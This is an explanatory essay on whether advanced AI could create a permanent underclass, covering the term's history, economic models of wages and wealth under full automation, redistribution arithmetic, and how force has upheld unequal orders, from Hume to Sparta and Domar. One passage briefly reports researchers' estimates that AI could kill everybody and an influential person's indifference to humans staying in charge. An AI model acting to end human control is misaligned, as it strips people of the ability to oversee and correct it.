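# Whether advanced AI could create a permanent underclass, and how unequal rights have rested on force

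## What "permanent underclass" means

A permanent underclass is a group excluded from wealth and political influence, with no way out for its members or their descendants. Since 2025, people in the American AI industry have used the phrase for the fear that whoever owns little when full automation arrives will own little for good. Full automation means that AI and robots do every paid task as well as people and more cheaply. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, brought the phrase to general readers in a 2026 *New York Times* essay. She described a belief that people have a limited time to build wealth, after which the rich will have machines to do their bidding and everyone else will live on "welfare scraps".

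The word "underclass" predates this use by about sixty years, and some of the current disagreement comes from people using it in its older senses.

### From Myrdal to the 1980s

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal more or less introduced the word "underclass" into English in *Challenge to Affluence* (1963), adapting an old-fashioned Swedish term for the lower class. He meant the unemployed, the underemployed and those gradually becoming unemployable, a group increasingly cut off from the rest of the country. He thought the cause was economic. *READING: Gunnar Myrdal*, by the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026), reconstructs the argument. New machinery on farms and in factories reduced demand for unskilled workers and many old crafts, and raised it for people with schooling. Large firms added to the effect by hiring on credentials, tests and interviews. Educated workers did overtime while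 others stayed jobless for years, and their children inherited the disadvantage through slums, poor schools and bad health. Economic growth alone would not bring these people back into work, because they lacked the skills that growing firms wanted and often did not live where the jobs were.

Myrdal did not think that machines made an underclass inevitable. Sweden automated too, but it had full employment. Firms there bought machines because workers were hard to find, and the state paid to retrain and move people whose jobs disappeared. For the United States, he predicted stagnation and rising unemployment unless policy changed radically. He was soon proved wrong. The decade after the book brought some of the strongest growth in modern American history, and unemployment fell sharply. DeLong still thinks Myrdal's long-run worry may have been right, and perhaps it was, but the failed forecast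 is a reason to be cautious about predictions that AI will create an underclass within two or three years.

By the 1980s the word had come to describe people's conduct rather than their position in the labour market. The journalist Ken Auletta, in *The Underclass* (1982), applied it to long-term welfare recipients, street criminals, addicts and drifters. Jencks (1989) remarked in *What is the underclass—and is it growing?* that the term suited Auletta because it was evocative enough to catch readers' attention while being vague enough to cover everything that interested him. The sociologist William Julius Wilson returned to an economic explanation in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), tracing conditions in the inner cities largely to the departure of big industries in the 1970s.

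Isabel Sawhill, an economist at the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, defined the underclass by behaviour, as the Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 in *New Underclass Has More Problems Than Being Poor, Economist Finds*. She identified 880 neighbourhoods where many people broke four norms that Americans widely share: finish school, have no children before you can support them, work, and obey the law. Almost all of these neighbourhoods were in inner cities, and she put their underclass population at 2.5 million in 1980, three times the figure for 1970. By comparison, 33 million Americans were officially poor in 1987. By her definition, a drug dealer with plenty of cash could belong to the underclass, while a poor widow might not. Her remedies focused less on conduct and included preschool places, better-paid inner-city principals and housing vouchers for families who wanted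 to leave.

*A contextual definition of the underclass* (Van Haitsma, 1989) identifies four elements in the competing definitions, which writers used alone or together: chronic poverty, unusual ways of earning a living and forming families, the concentration of either in certain places, and their transmission from parents to children. Only the last comes close to meaning "permanent". A critic in the American left-wing magazine *Dissent* objected that the word inevitably raises the question of whether the neediest people are "worthy of redemption". In his later history of the term, the sociologist Loïc Wacquant calls the underclass of those years a "racialized folk devil".

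### The phrase in Silicon Valley

When people use the term about AI, they are returning, probably unintentionally, to Myrdal's idea of people the economy no longer needs. But Myrdal worried about a minority at the bottom, while the present fear includes the median person and comes with a deadline.

Kyle Chayka wrote about the phrase in *The New Yorker* in 2025. Van Badham's column *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'* attributes the prediction in Chayka's piece to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to match or exceed human capacity by 2027, then make its own programmers unnecessary, and then take everyone else's job. Badham describes Aschenbrenner as still working at OpenAI, but he left in 2024. Online, the prediction became advice that you have two or three years to escape the permanent underclass. As the blogger michaeldeank explains it, this is the last chance to build wealth,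 because employers will afterwards use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and eventually robots. Westenberg, in *The "Permanent Underclass" is a myth*, reports seeing versions that give people three, six or twelve months.

By Sun's account, most people in the AI industry do not literally believe in a permanent underclass, but they do expect mass job losses within a few years and more inequality. Sun interviewed more than fifty researchers, economists and policy specialists for her essay, and she reports in a follow-up, *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), that most people she knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she called the phrase in many ways "an edgy joke", but also said that most of the researchers she asked at the leading AI companies had no idea what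 they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades.

Sun thinks the joke changes what people do. A friend in a doctoral programme at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early and join AI companies, and Sun has heard others say they made such a move because they feared being trapped. This evidence is thin. As Sun partly concedes, salaries in the millions would attract students whatever they believed about the future, and nobody has run a survey that could separate the two motives.

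### Four claims in one phrase

People who talk about the permanent underclass usually don't distinguish between low income, a lack of wealth, a lack of mobility, and a lack of political power or equal rights, though people can easily have some of these problems without the others.

Suppose an invented couple, Ruth and Daniel Hallam, own a house worth $900,000 and live on a pension of $18,000 a year. Their income is low, but they have wealth and the vote, and their daughter, Amy, is about to qualify as a doctor. If they instead earned $200,000 a year, rented their flat and spent every cent, they would have no wealth but would still have a good income, the vote and prospects.

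Or suppose that every family once received a block of shares that nobody may sell or add to. The Hallams' block pays them $90,000 a year and they vote like everyone else, but nothing they or Amy do can move them up or down. Plenty of people would take that deal, at least while voters could still change it. In the last case, the Hallams are comfortable pensioners without a vote. They have savings and a home, and Amy can grow rich in any business she likes, but a few families choose the government and the judges. The Hallams have everything money can buy, but they keep it only as long as those families let them.

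Real combinations are less tidy. In China, Sun came across "full-time children", young adults whose parents and grandparents pay them to keep house and keep them company. They have an income, but she doubts that it leads to any wealth of their own. DeLong cites present-day South Africa as an example of what Myrdal feared: the top tenth receives about 70 percent of pre-tax income, unemployment exceeds 30 percent, and the bottom half of the Black population remains stuck while a Black elite pulls ahead. All these groups have had the vote since 1994. Equal rights have led to substantial redistribution there, but most people are still outside the productive part of the economy.

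By contrast, the political scenario in Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* concerns whole countries that develop no advanced AI of their own. He worries that their citizens would have almost no say in a world that others run, even as they keep working and grow healthier and richer by today's standards.

So answering one of the four claims may leave the others unanswered. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, addresses low income. It does not by itself give anyone capital, a way to move up or leverage over the government. A household could live well on such a payment and still belong to a permanent underclass as defined at the start of this section.

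The different senses also explain a disagreement about whether AI will create an underclass. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) denies that AI will produce one but warns that an AI-funded basic income might. It uses "underclass" in Sawhill's sense: people who could work but live on benefits instead, and who are more prone to crime and drug use. City Journal, which a free-market think tank publishes, points out that small cash payments tend to reduce work a little and that larger programmes reduce it more. That may well be right, and it is relevant to what to do about a few bad years in the job market. The argument is much weaker under full automation, because there would be hardly any jobs for people to turn down. City Journal does not expect full automation, so its position is consistent, but it concerns a different group of people from the one Sun was writing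 about.

### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the fear is an argument in four steps:

1. Work loses its value.
2. Economic positions freeze.
3. The majority loses its leverage.
4. Those on top stay there and deny the rest equal standing.

To see whether work is losing value, economists would look at the labour share, the part of national income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital. The labour share can fall without anyone getting poorer. If national income rises from 100 to 300 while total wages stay at 60, the labour share drops from 60 to 20 percent, but the average worker earns as much as before. The permanent-underclass argument requires a worse outcome, in which wages are too low to live on or save from.

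City Journal rejects this step because human wants are infinite, so labour freed from one task always finds another. Sun replies that more demand for goods has meant more demand for people only because production always needed people somewhere. Programming tools, for example, outdo junior engineers but not senior ones, so demand for senior engineers is rising for now, but this may not last if the tools keep improving. Westenberg argues that predictions of this kind have failed repeatedly. That record deserves weight, but it comes from machines that left people plenty to do, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will do the same. Sun does not endorse the extreme case. She calls present systems "a far cry from full automation" and says she has no clue about the very long run. She is worried about the next few years, and quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's remark that "the short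 run can be a lifetime".

Most people who start without capital acquire it through wages, so if wages disappeared, people's economic positions would tend to become fixed. But wealth also moves through luck, inheritance, taxation and other means, so the loss of wages alone would not necessarily make those positions permanent.

Leverage is a group's ability to make others take account of it by withholding work, taxes or military service, or by revolting. A population whose work nobody needs has lost one source of leverage and perhaps others. Leicht objects that the people who might become an underclass hold considerable political power today, and that the American government could tax the AI companies, expropriate them or forbid automation outright. He expects the companies and moderate politicians to offer concessions to avoid that. If he is right, the majority can use its leverage before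 losing it. The gains might still not last, since someone would have to be able to defend this year's concessions in thirty years' time.

The last step is more political than economic. Equal standing means having the same basic legal and political rights as everyone else, whatever one's wealth. A group can have equal standing without leverage, or the reverse. Factory workers without the vote could still strike, and a voter whom nobody needs still has, on paper, the same rights as a billionaire. Rulers have usually also wanted legitimacy, which means that the people they rule, or those who enforce their rule, believe the rulers are entitled to be obeyed. An elite that no longer needed the majority might be able to deny it equal standing but choose not to, because it still cared about its legitimacy or didn't want to take anyone's rights away.

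Each step could fail even if the earlier ones happen. As a purely hypothetical example, someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 24 percent for the whole chain. A person can therefore find each step likely and still doubt that all of them will happen.

Some people think the phrase is too optimistic, because it assumes that somebody escapes. Fernando Borretti, a software engineer and essayist, argues that owning capital would not save the owners either. Sun told 80,000 Hours that it is not uncommon for researchers at the AI companies to put the chance that AI kills everybody at around 10 percent. She has also met a few influential people in the field who care little whether humans stay in charge. One told her that he was more worried about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant humans,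 including rich ones.

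## How class positions could freeze when wages disappear

Without wages, a family's wealth would grow mostly through compound interest, so it would depend on what the family started with, what its investments earned, and how much of those earnings it saved. A family that started with nothing would have nothing to invest.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

Machines have replaced workers in one task after another for two centuries, and wages have mostly risen. The standard explanation is that labour and capital (everything else productive, such as tools, buildings and software) each make the other more productive. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, illustrate this with hammers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers earn more.

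In their essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel respond to Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the fortunes of the rich tend to outgrow everyone else's unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs intervene. They think he was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich raised wages, which limited its effect on inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. But they think Piketty will be right once robots can do the work of people.

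Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when the change would come. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They treat work as a long list of small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that limit rises each year. Doing more of one task does not make up well for leaving another undone.

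As it moves, automation releases workers, who crowd into the remaining tasks and drive down the pay there. Investment works in the other direction, because more machines make the tasks that only people can do scarcer and more valuable. If there is no limit to how hard tasks can get, and enough hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, the line eventually passes it, and wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work, however much people have saved. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

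| Scenario | How fast machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
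| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that machines never reach | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse while there are still tasks that only people do, because too many workers compete for them. In the last scenario, the collapse looks permanent in year five but ends by year ten. Someone living through the early years could not easily tell which path they were on.

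When wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, they do not fall to zero. The parameter values the simulations share imply a fall of nearly two-thirds, from about 1.40 units to 0.50. The final wage is exactly what a worker in the model would produce without machines, so workers lose the premium they earned by being scarce. These simulations hold general productivity constant. When Korinek and Suh also let AI speed up research, all incomes rise, including wages.

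Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic about the level of wages but just as pessimistic about their share of income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy or logistics. Other work is "supplementary", and his examples include hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics. Given enough computing power, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Employers will not pay a person more than a computer would cost for the same job, so that cost caps every wage, even in jobs that machines never take. Because the cap stays fixed while computing keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

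Yet Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. A small, representative group of them could set up a zone without AI, make everything the old way, and produce as much per head as before. If that were more than they earn outside, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

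Restrepo's proof is sound on its assumptions, but it compares full automation with an economy that has no computers. In their reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" because people today start from partial automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, and that scarce minerals or space could undermine the result. Restrepo agrees that his argument weakens if production needs other scarce resources. His theorem is compatible with Korinek and Suh's simulations because workers under full automation would do at least as well as people without computers but could do much worse than people today.

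He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On the lowest estimate, eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10^24. Even if someone worked out how to build AGI tomorrow, computing power would have to grow several thousandfold to match that total, or several millionfold on the highest estimate. Thompson and colleagues doubt that growth will be quick. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent by 2018, though specialised AI chips have held up better. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that AI could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This evidence gives good reason to expect a delay, but weaker reason to expect a different outcome.

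### Would anyone still pay for people?

Restrepo's result depends on machines being able to do all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes only that assumption. If machines can never do one essential physical task, and mental and physical work each earn a fixed share of income, then workers keep the physical share permanently. If that share is 30 percent, they would still receive 30 percent of all income after mental output had grown a millionfold.

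The more common hope is that people will keep paying for work done by other people. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, made this case in a 2026 interview with Patel, in which Trammell also took part. Imas expects scarcity to survive in what he calls the relational sector, where part of what customers pay for is the presence of a human. He includes more than performers such as ballerinas. A machine could do all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, and patients might still pay extra to hear the result from a person.

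Some evidence comes from one of Imas's experiments, in which people bid real money for an art print. When the print was one of a kind, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When it was one of 500, the human version lost much of its value, while the AI version was worth the same as before. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with one artist. This slightly weakens the case that such preferences will employ hundreds of millions of people, though an hour with a nurse or a tutor is probably more like the single print than one of the 500.

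Trammell replied that a Mongolian several centuries ago, told that machines would make everything cheap, might have predicted that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horse transport they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again but allows that it could go either way. Patel added that spending would leak out of the human economy, because human baristas would spend some of their pay on goods from the automated economy while robots would spend nothing on baristas.

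Patel also found a problem with his own side of the argument. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing's share of spending has shrunk because its price fell faster than people found uses for it. An economy full of robots could likewise spend little on them. The outcome then depends on how fast people find new uses for machines. Imas says that nobody has the data, and he wants surveys that measure how much more people would pay to keep a human in each kind of work.

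Restrepo doubts that people will keep preferring human workers once machines are good enough. An AI therapist that knew a patient perfectly and was available at any hour might persuade people who now insist on a human, and few parents would refuse a better treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans by law or custom, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible.

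Even if labour keeps a large share of income, most people might not benefit. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation reduces the value of most workers' labour. If the relational sector pays a few beloved performers and doctors very well, total wages could stay high while most people earn little.

### The job market in 2026

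There is no sign in current employment data that wages are disappearing. Imas notes that the share of prime-age Americans in work is the highest on record apart from the peak around 2000. Labour has long received roughly 60 percent of national income, and economists dispute whether the decline some see in recent decades is real or caused by changes in accounting.

The clearest warning sign is among young workers. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The rest of the update supports the opening words of its title, "No Widespread Displacement". The gap is hard to attribute to AI alone, because the occupations that use AI most, such as programming, also went through a hiring boom and bust. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025)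 matched surveys of chatbot use with official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. Their study covers an earlier period and weaker systems, so it contradicts the American finding less than it seems to.

These numbers are more useful for judging the next few years than the effects of full automation, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline wages rise for a while before they collapse. Imas points to American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940 even though the technology to replace them already existed. Most of the operators found other work, at lower pay. He considers such gradual job loss one of the worst outcomes politically, because governments treat sudden unemployment as an emergency but may hardly respond to a slow decline in earnings.

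### When wealth comes only from wealth

If wages disappeared and all income came from capital, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, assuming everyone's capital earned the same rate of return. The American Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

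It would probably be worse than that, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres, and its value often depends on being near jobs. The Hallams, the invented couple with the $900,000 house, may therefore be less safe than they look. Company shares would probably do better, but their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient over 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. Stakes in private AI start-ups are more concentrated still. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and small investors can rarely buy into those firms.

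Trammell and Patel say income inequality would settle at some high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided shocks to their wealth, saved the same proportion and earned the same return. The highest national Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich go on saving a larger proportion and earning higher returns, as they have in the past, inequality keeps rising. Trammell and Patel see a similar freeze between countries. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines and know-how for underused workers. Once production no longer depends on workers, incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country began with.

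Starting a business is the obvious way for an outsider to become rich. In a December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L argued that this route would narrow too. Money doesn't reliably buy talent today, because rich people often cannot tell who is good and many gifted people want something other than money. This helps outsiders. When talent is software, an owner can buy as many copies as the budget allows, and ambitious people without capital cannot succeed. Trammell and Patel reach the same view from the investor's side, arguing that founders will stop changing the ranking of fortunes once entrepreneurs are machines that people own and bequeath.

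A simple calculation, not taken from any of these works, shows how fixed positions would become. One family has $100,000 in shares, another has $10 million, and neither earns wages. Each fortune grows at its rate of return minus the fraction the family consumes. If both fortunes grow at the same rate, both families get richer and the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1 indefinitely. If the rich family's fortune grows 2 percentage points a year faster, the ratio after 50 years is 100 × e^(0.02 × 50), or about 272 to 1.

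Thrift would help few people catch up. If the poorer family has the 2-point advantage instead, it needs about 230 years to draw level. Luck offers a slightly better chance if the families invest differently. Suppose each fortune swings independently by about 20 percent a year, which is normal for shares. The poorer family then has roughly a 1 percent chance of being ahead after 50 years. If both families own the same index fund, their fortunes rise and fall together, so luck does not change their ranking.

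### How long rank lasts when people earn wages

Family rank can last longer than many people assume, even where people earn wages. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, matched surnames in Florence's tax records from 1427 with those of taxpayers in 2011. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 percent more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th. The difference in wealth was somewhat over 10 percent. The original gaps had almost entirely disappeared, but a trace remained after nearly six centuries. The method cannot follow families who left the city or died out, and it treats people with the same surname as relatives when some are not.

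The economic historian Gregory Clark claims that families keep their status for much longer than ordinary comparisons of parents' and children's incomes suggest. Those comparisons usually find that 20 to 50 percent of a family's relative advantage passes to the next generation. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark followed rare and elite surnames in several countries and concluded that families pass on 70 to 80 percent of their relative status in each generation, almost regardless of schools, welfare states or revolutions. At 75 percent, a family keeps 42 percent of its original advantage after three generations and takes ten to fall to about 6 percent, a level it would reach in three generations at 40 percent.

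Clark thinks ordinary studies underestimate persistence because income in any one year is a poor guide to a family's underlying status, and that averaging across people who share a surname removes the noise. But Torche and Corvalan (2018) showed that surname averages measure persistence between groups, which can be high because of ethnicity or region even when individual families move freely within them. Vosters (2018) tested Clark's explanation on American families by combining several measures of parents' status. If Clark were right, her estimate of persistence should have risen sharply towards his, but it rose only a little. His figure probably describes a few unusual groups better than it describes families in general.

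The reason family status persists matters more here than exactly how much it persists. Clark attributes the persistence largely to abilities that families pass down, which raise income mainly through work. If he is right, full automation would break the link between inherited ability and status, and inherited capital would take ability's place. Barone and Mocetti suggest that part of the persistence in Florence comes from low mobility before industrialization. That precedent is more worrying because wealth then meant land and other property, and a clever person without any had few ways to rise.

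### What a transfer can undo

Taxing income from capital and sharing out the proceeds can greatly narrow wealth gaps. Suppose that capital earns 10 percent a year, the state takes 20 percent of that income and divides it equally, and every household consumes the same fraction of its wealth. Each household then receives 2 percent of average wealth every year. A household without shares pays none of the tax, while a very rich one pays far more than it gets back. Relative to average wealth, each household's distance from the average shrinks by 2 percent a year and halves in about 35 years.

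If one family starts with a fifth of average wealth and another with 20 times the average, the gap is again 100 to 1. With the tax, it narrows to about 17 to 1 after 35 years and about 11 to 1 after 50. The tax can even limit a lasting advantage. If the richest 1 percent always saved enough for their fortunes to grow 2 percentage points faster than other people's, their share of wealth would settle at around 10 percent with the tax, whereas without it they would eventually own almost everything.

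The calculation has a hole in it, though. A household with no wealth that consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth consumes nothing. It saves its entire transfer and starves. To repair this, let *x* be a household's wealth divided by the average. Let *t* be the transfer, *w* any wages and *n* the cost of necessities, each the same for every household and measured as a fraction of average wealth. Beyond necessities, everyone consumes the same proportion of wealth as before. Then:

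yearly change in *x* = (*t* + *w* − *n*) × (1 − *x*)

With a transfer of 2 percent, no wages and no necessities, this gives the 35-year figure. If necessities cost 1 percent of average wealth, closing half the gap takes about 69 years. If they cost 2 percent, the bracket is zero and every family stays where it is, even though the tax is fully in force. The poor spend the whole transfer on necessities and end each year owning what they owned at the start. If necessities cost more than 2 percent, the poor fall further behind. If average wealth is $500,000, the transfer is $10,000 a year, and few households could save much of that at today's prices.

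The equation also shows why the argument about human services matters. Wages worth 2 percent of average wealth would have the same effect as the tax, and if capital earns 10 percent, that requires a labour share of only about 17 percent. A small labour share could keep people moving between classes, as long as they earned fairly equal wages and could save them.

The common reply that relative wealth won't matter when machines make everything cheap has considerable merit. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year, enough to multiply it tenfold in about 14 years. Two percent of that larger economy would equal a fifth of everything produced today. Cheap necessities would also make it easier to save, so abundance could make class positions less fixed as well as making the poorest people comfortable.

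But machines cannot make more of some things, such as beachfront, so these do not get cheaper. A household that bids against robot factories for land or energy may find its cost of living rising with the economy. Korinek and Suh show that such fixed resources can hold back growth and make the fall in wages worse. There is little sign of this so far. Trammell and Patel put the income share of natural resources below 5 percent and say it could be a long time before it rises much. They also note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Much of what people fear about a permanent underclass is having no say over how others use their wealth, and cheap food and medicine would not change that.

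Whether class positions freeze also depends on what the state hands out. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals, assuming that AI does all essential work and people remain in control of it. They expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital, especially computers and robots, because AI software is easy to copy but the hardware it runs on is not. In their analysis, a basic income funded by a capital tax makes incomes more equal but leaves ownership unchanged. This is the frozen case described above, in which people spend all they receive. "Universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in the productive capital itself, also equalises ownership, and its payments grow with the economy without a vote to increase them.

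However, people must not be able to sell their stakes. If they could, Growiec and colleagues expect the benefit to collapse, presumably because households short of money would sell to those with plenty. This restriction would leave people much like the Hallams with their unsellable block of shares, secure but with little to trade for a better position.

The choice of tax also matters. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text or other data that AI models process. At a 10 percent rate, a company would pay 10 cents for each dollar of use it billed. Governments could collect the tax where people use the AI, even if the company and its computers were abroad. Growiec and colleagues think this tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, but they rank it last in the long run because it falls on software whose share of income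 is shrinking. Irwin and colleagues explicitly address the period before AI replaces labour entirely, so a government could sensibly start with a token tax and move to a capital tax later. However, owners can move capital abroad, and most of these economists think countries would have to cooperate to tax it.

Whether an underclass becomes permanent therefore depends on policy as well as technology. The same machines could keep families in their class positions for centuries or bring them noticeably closer together within a lifetime, depending on the tax, the cost of living and who owns the shares. However, a tax on people who own nearly everything could be hard to sustain for thirty-five years, especially if the owners set the rate, as they do in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025).

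## How force keeps an unequal order in place

People who own little have usually outnumbered those who own most things, and in principle they could take what they need, but they rarely try. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that nothing in human affairs was more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. He argued that because force is "always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them.

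Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that their government benefits them, that its rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He thought fear was secondary, because a tyrant's own strength reaches only a few people and others must do the rest. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers who did the driving, his mamluks or Praetorian guards, "like men, by their opinion".

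This concession is larger than Hume makes it sound, because if only the guards need persuading, most of the population can hate the order without threatening it. Hume adds that power may rest on what each person presumes other people believe. Even the guards might then obey a ruler none of them supports, because each expects the others to obey.

### What violence does

Suppose a lord has 20 armed guards and 1,000 villagers. If 200 villagers attack together, they win, but any smaller group loses and its members hang. A villager who expects only 50 others to join will stay at home, however much he hates the lord. The lord can therefore rule villagers who could defeat him, as long as he stops 200 of them from finding out that they agree. He can do this with fairly little effort by banning meetings and hanging the first organiser.

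Punishing refusal can also take little effort, because a threat may work without anyone carrying it out. Suppose a serf would gain 100 coins by escaping but lose 400 if the lord caught him. With a 30 percent chance of capture, running away is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 coins on average, so he stays. If every serf makes the same calculation, nobody runs and the lord punishes nobody, so a lack of escapes and punishments is poor evidence that force is absent. The lord must still pay for the riders and dogs that make capture likely. If he lets the chance of capture fall to 10 percent, running away is worth 50 coins on average and serfs start to leave.

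Force also protects property, and this can make people work without anyone ordering them to. A family might grow 100 sacks of grain on open land. If guards keep the family off all the land, it will take a job that pays 40 sacks, because the alternative is hunger.

In a modern country, those guards usually work for the state rather than the landowner. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber did not think force was the state's normal or only means. A landlord can evict a tenant with a letter, but the letter works because both of them know that officers would eventually come if the tenant refused to leave.

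### Sparta, where the masters were the guards

The Spartans avoided Hume's problem of persuading the guards by doing the guarding themselves. The helots, a subject population in Laconia and neighbouring Messenia, farmed the land for a few thousand Spartan citizens. The poet Tyrtaeus described Messenians handing over half of what they grew. Herodotus says there were seven helots for every Spartan citizen at the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. His figure doesn't cover the whole population, but it suggests that the citizens were heavily outnumbered.

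Plutarch, citing Aristotle, reports that Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not bring religious guilt. Young men in an institution called the *krypteia* went into the countryside with daggers and killed helots at night. Thucydides describes a more calculated massacre, in which the Spartans invited the helots to pick out those who had served best in war, as if to free them. About 2,000 put on garlands and went round the temples, and soon afterwards they disappeared. The Spartans had reasoned that the men with the spirit to claim freedom first would also be the most likely to rebel.

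Controlling the helots also restricted the lives of Spartan citizens, who trained for war from boyhood and could not practise a trade. It often made Sparta hesitate to send its army far from home. After an earthquake in the 460s BC, helots rebelled and held out on Mount Ithome for years. Even so, the system lasted for centuries, and Messenia became free only after the Thebans defeated Sparta in 371 BC and invaded.

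Most of this evidence comes from outsiders, and Plutarch wrote about five centuries after the events. The historian Richard Talbert argued in 1989 that the helots were less rebellious, and the Spartans less afraid of them, than the tradition suggests. Paul Cartledge, who sees the relationship as a permanent struggle, rejected this. Neither terror nor loyalty easily explains events during the Theban invasion, when Sparta offered freedom to helots who would defend it. According to Xenophon, more than 6,000 volunteered, so many that the Spartans became afraid.

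### When it pays to bind people to the land

Landowners need to bind workers only if the workers have somewhere better to go. The economist Evsey Domar used this point to explain both serfdom and slavery in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published 1970).

A family that can grow 100 sacks of grain on land that is free for the taking won't work for less than 100 sacks, so an employer would have nothing left for himself. If the government gives all the land to lords but lets the peasants move, one lord might offer the family 60 sacks and a neighbour who is short of workers might offer 80, and competition pushes the pay back towards 100. But if the law forbids peasants to leave, a lord can let the family keep 50 sacks and take the other 50.

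Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had few landlords living on rent. Russia had abundant land and a landowning class, and its peasants lost their freedom.

From the late fifteenth century, Moscow's wars required more soldiers than its taxes could support, so the government paid them in land. It then conquered the Volga region, peasants left for the better soil there, and many soldiers had estates but nobody to work them. The richest magnates could attract peasants by offering privileges and protection, so they wanted peasants to be free to move. The soldiers wanted peasants barred from leaving, and over roughly a century the state took away the peasants' right to move.

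In Domar's account, binding people stops being worthwhile when there are too many of them. If an extra family produces 52 sacks and needs 50 to survive, owning it brings in 2 sacks, which is not enough to pay a guard. The lord can let such families go and still live comfortably on the rent he collects. They become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor".

### The Black Death in England

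Plague killed around half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Domar's hypothesis implies that this gave landlords a strong reason to tighten serfdom. Landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually did so, but serfdom collapsed in England, and Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value in explaining why.

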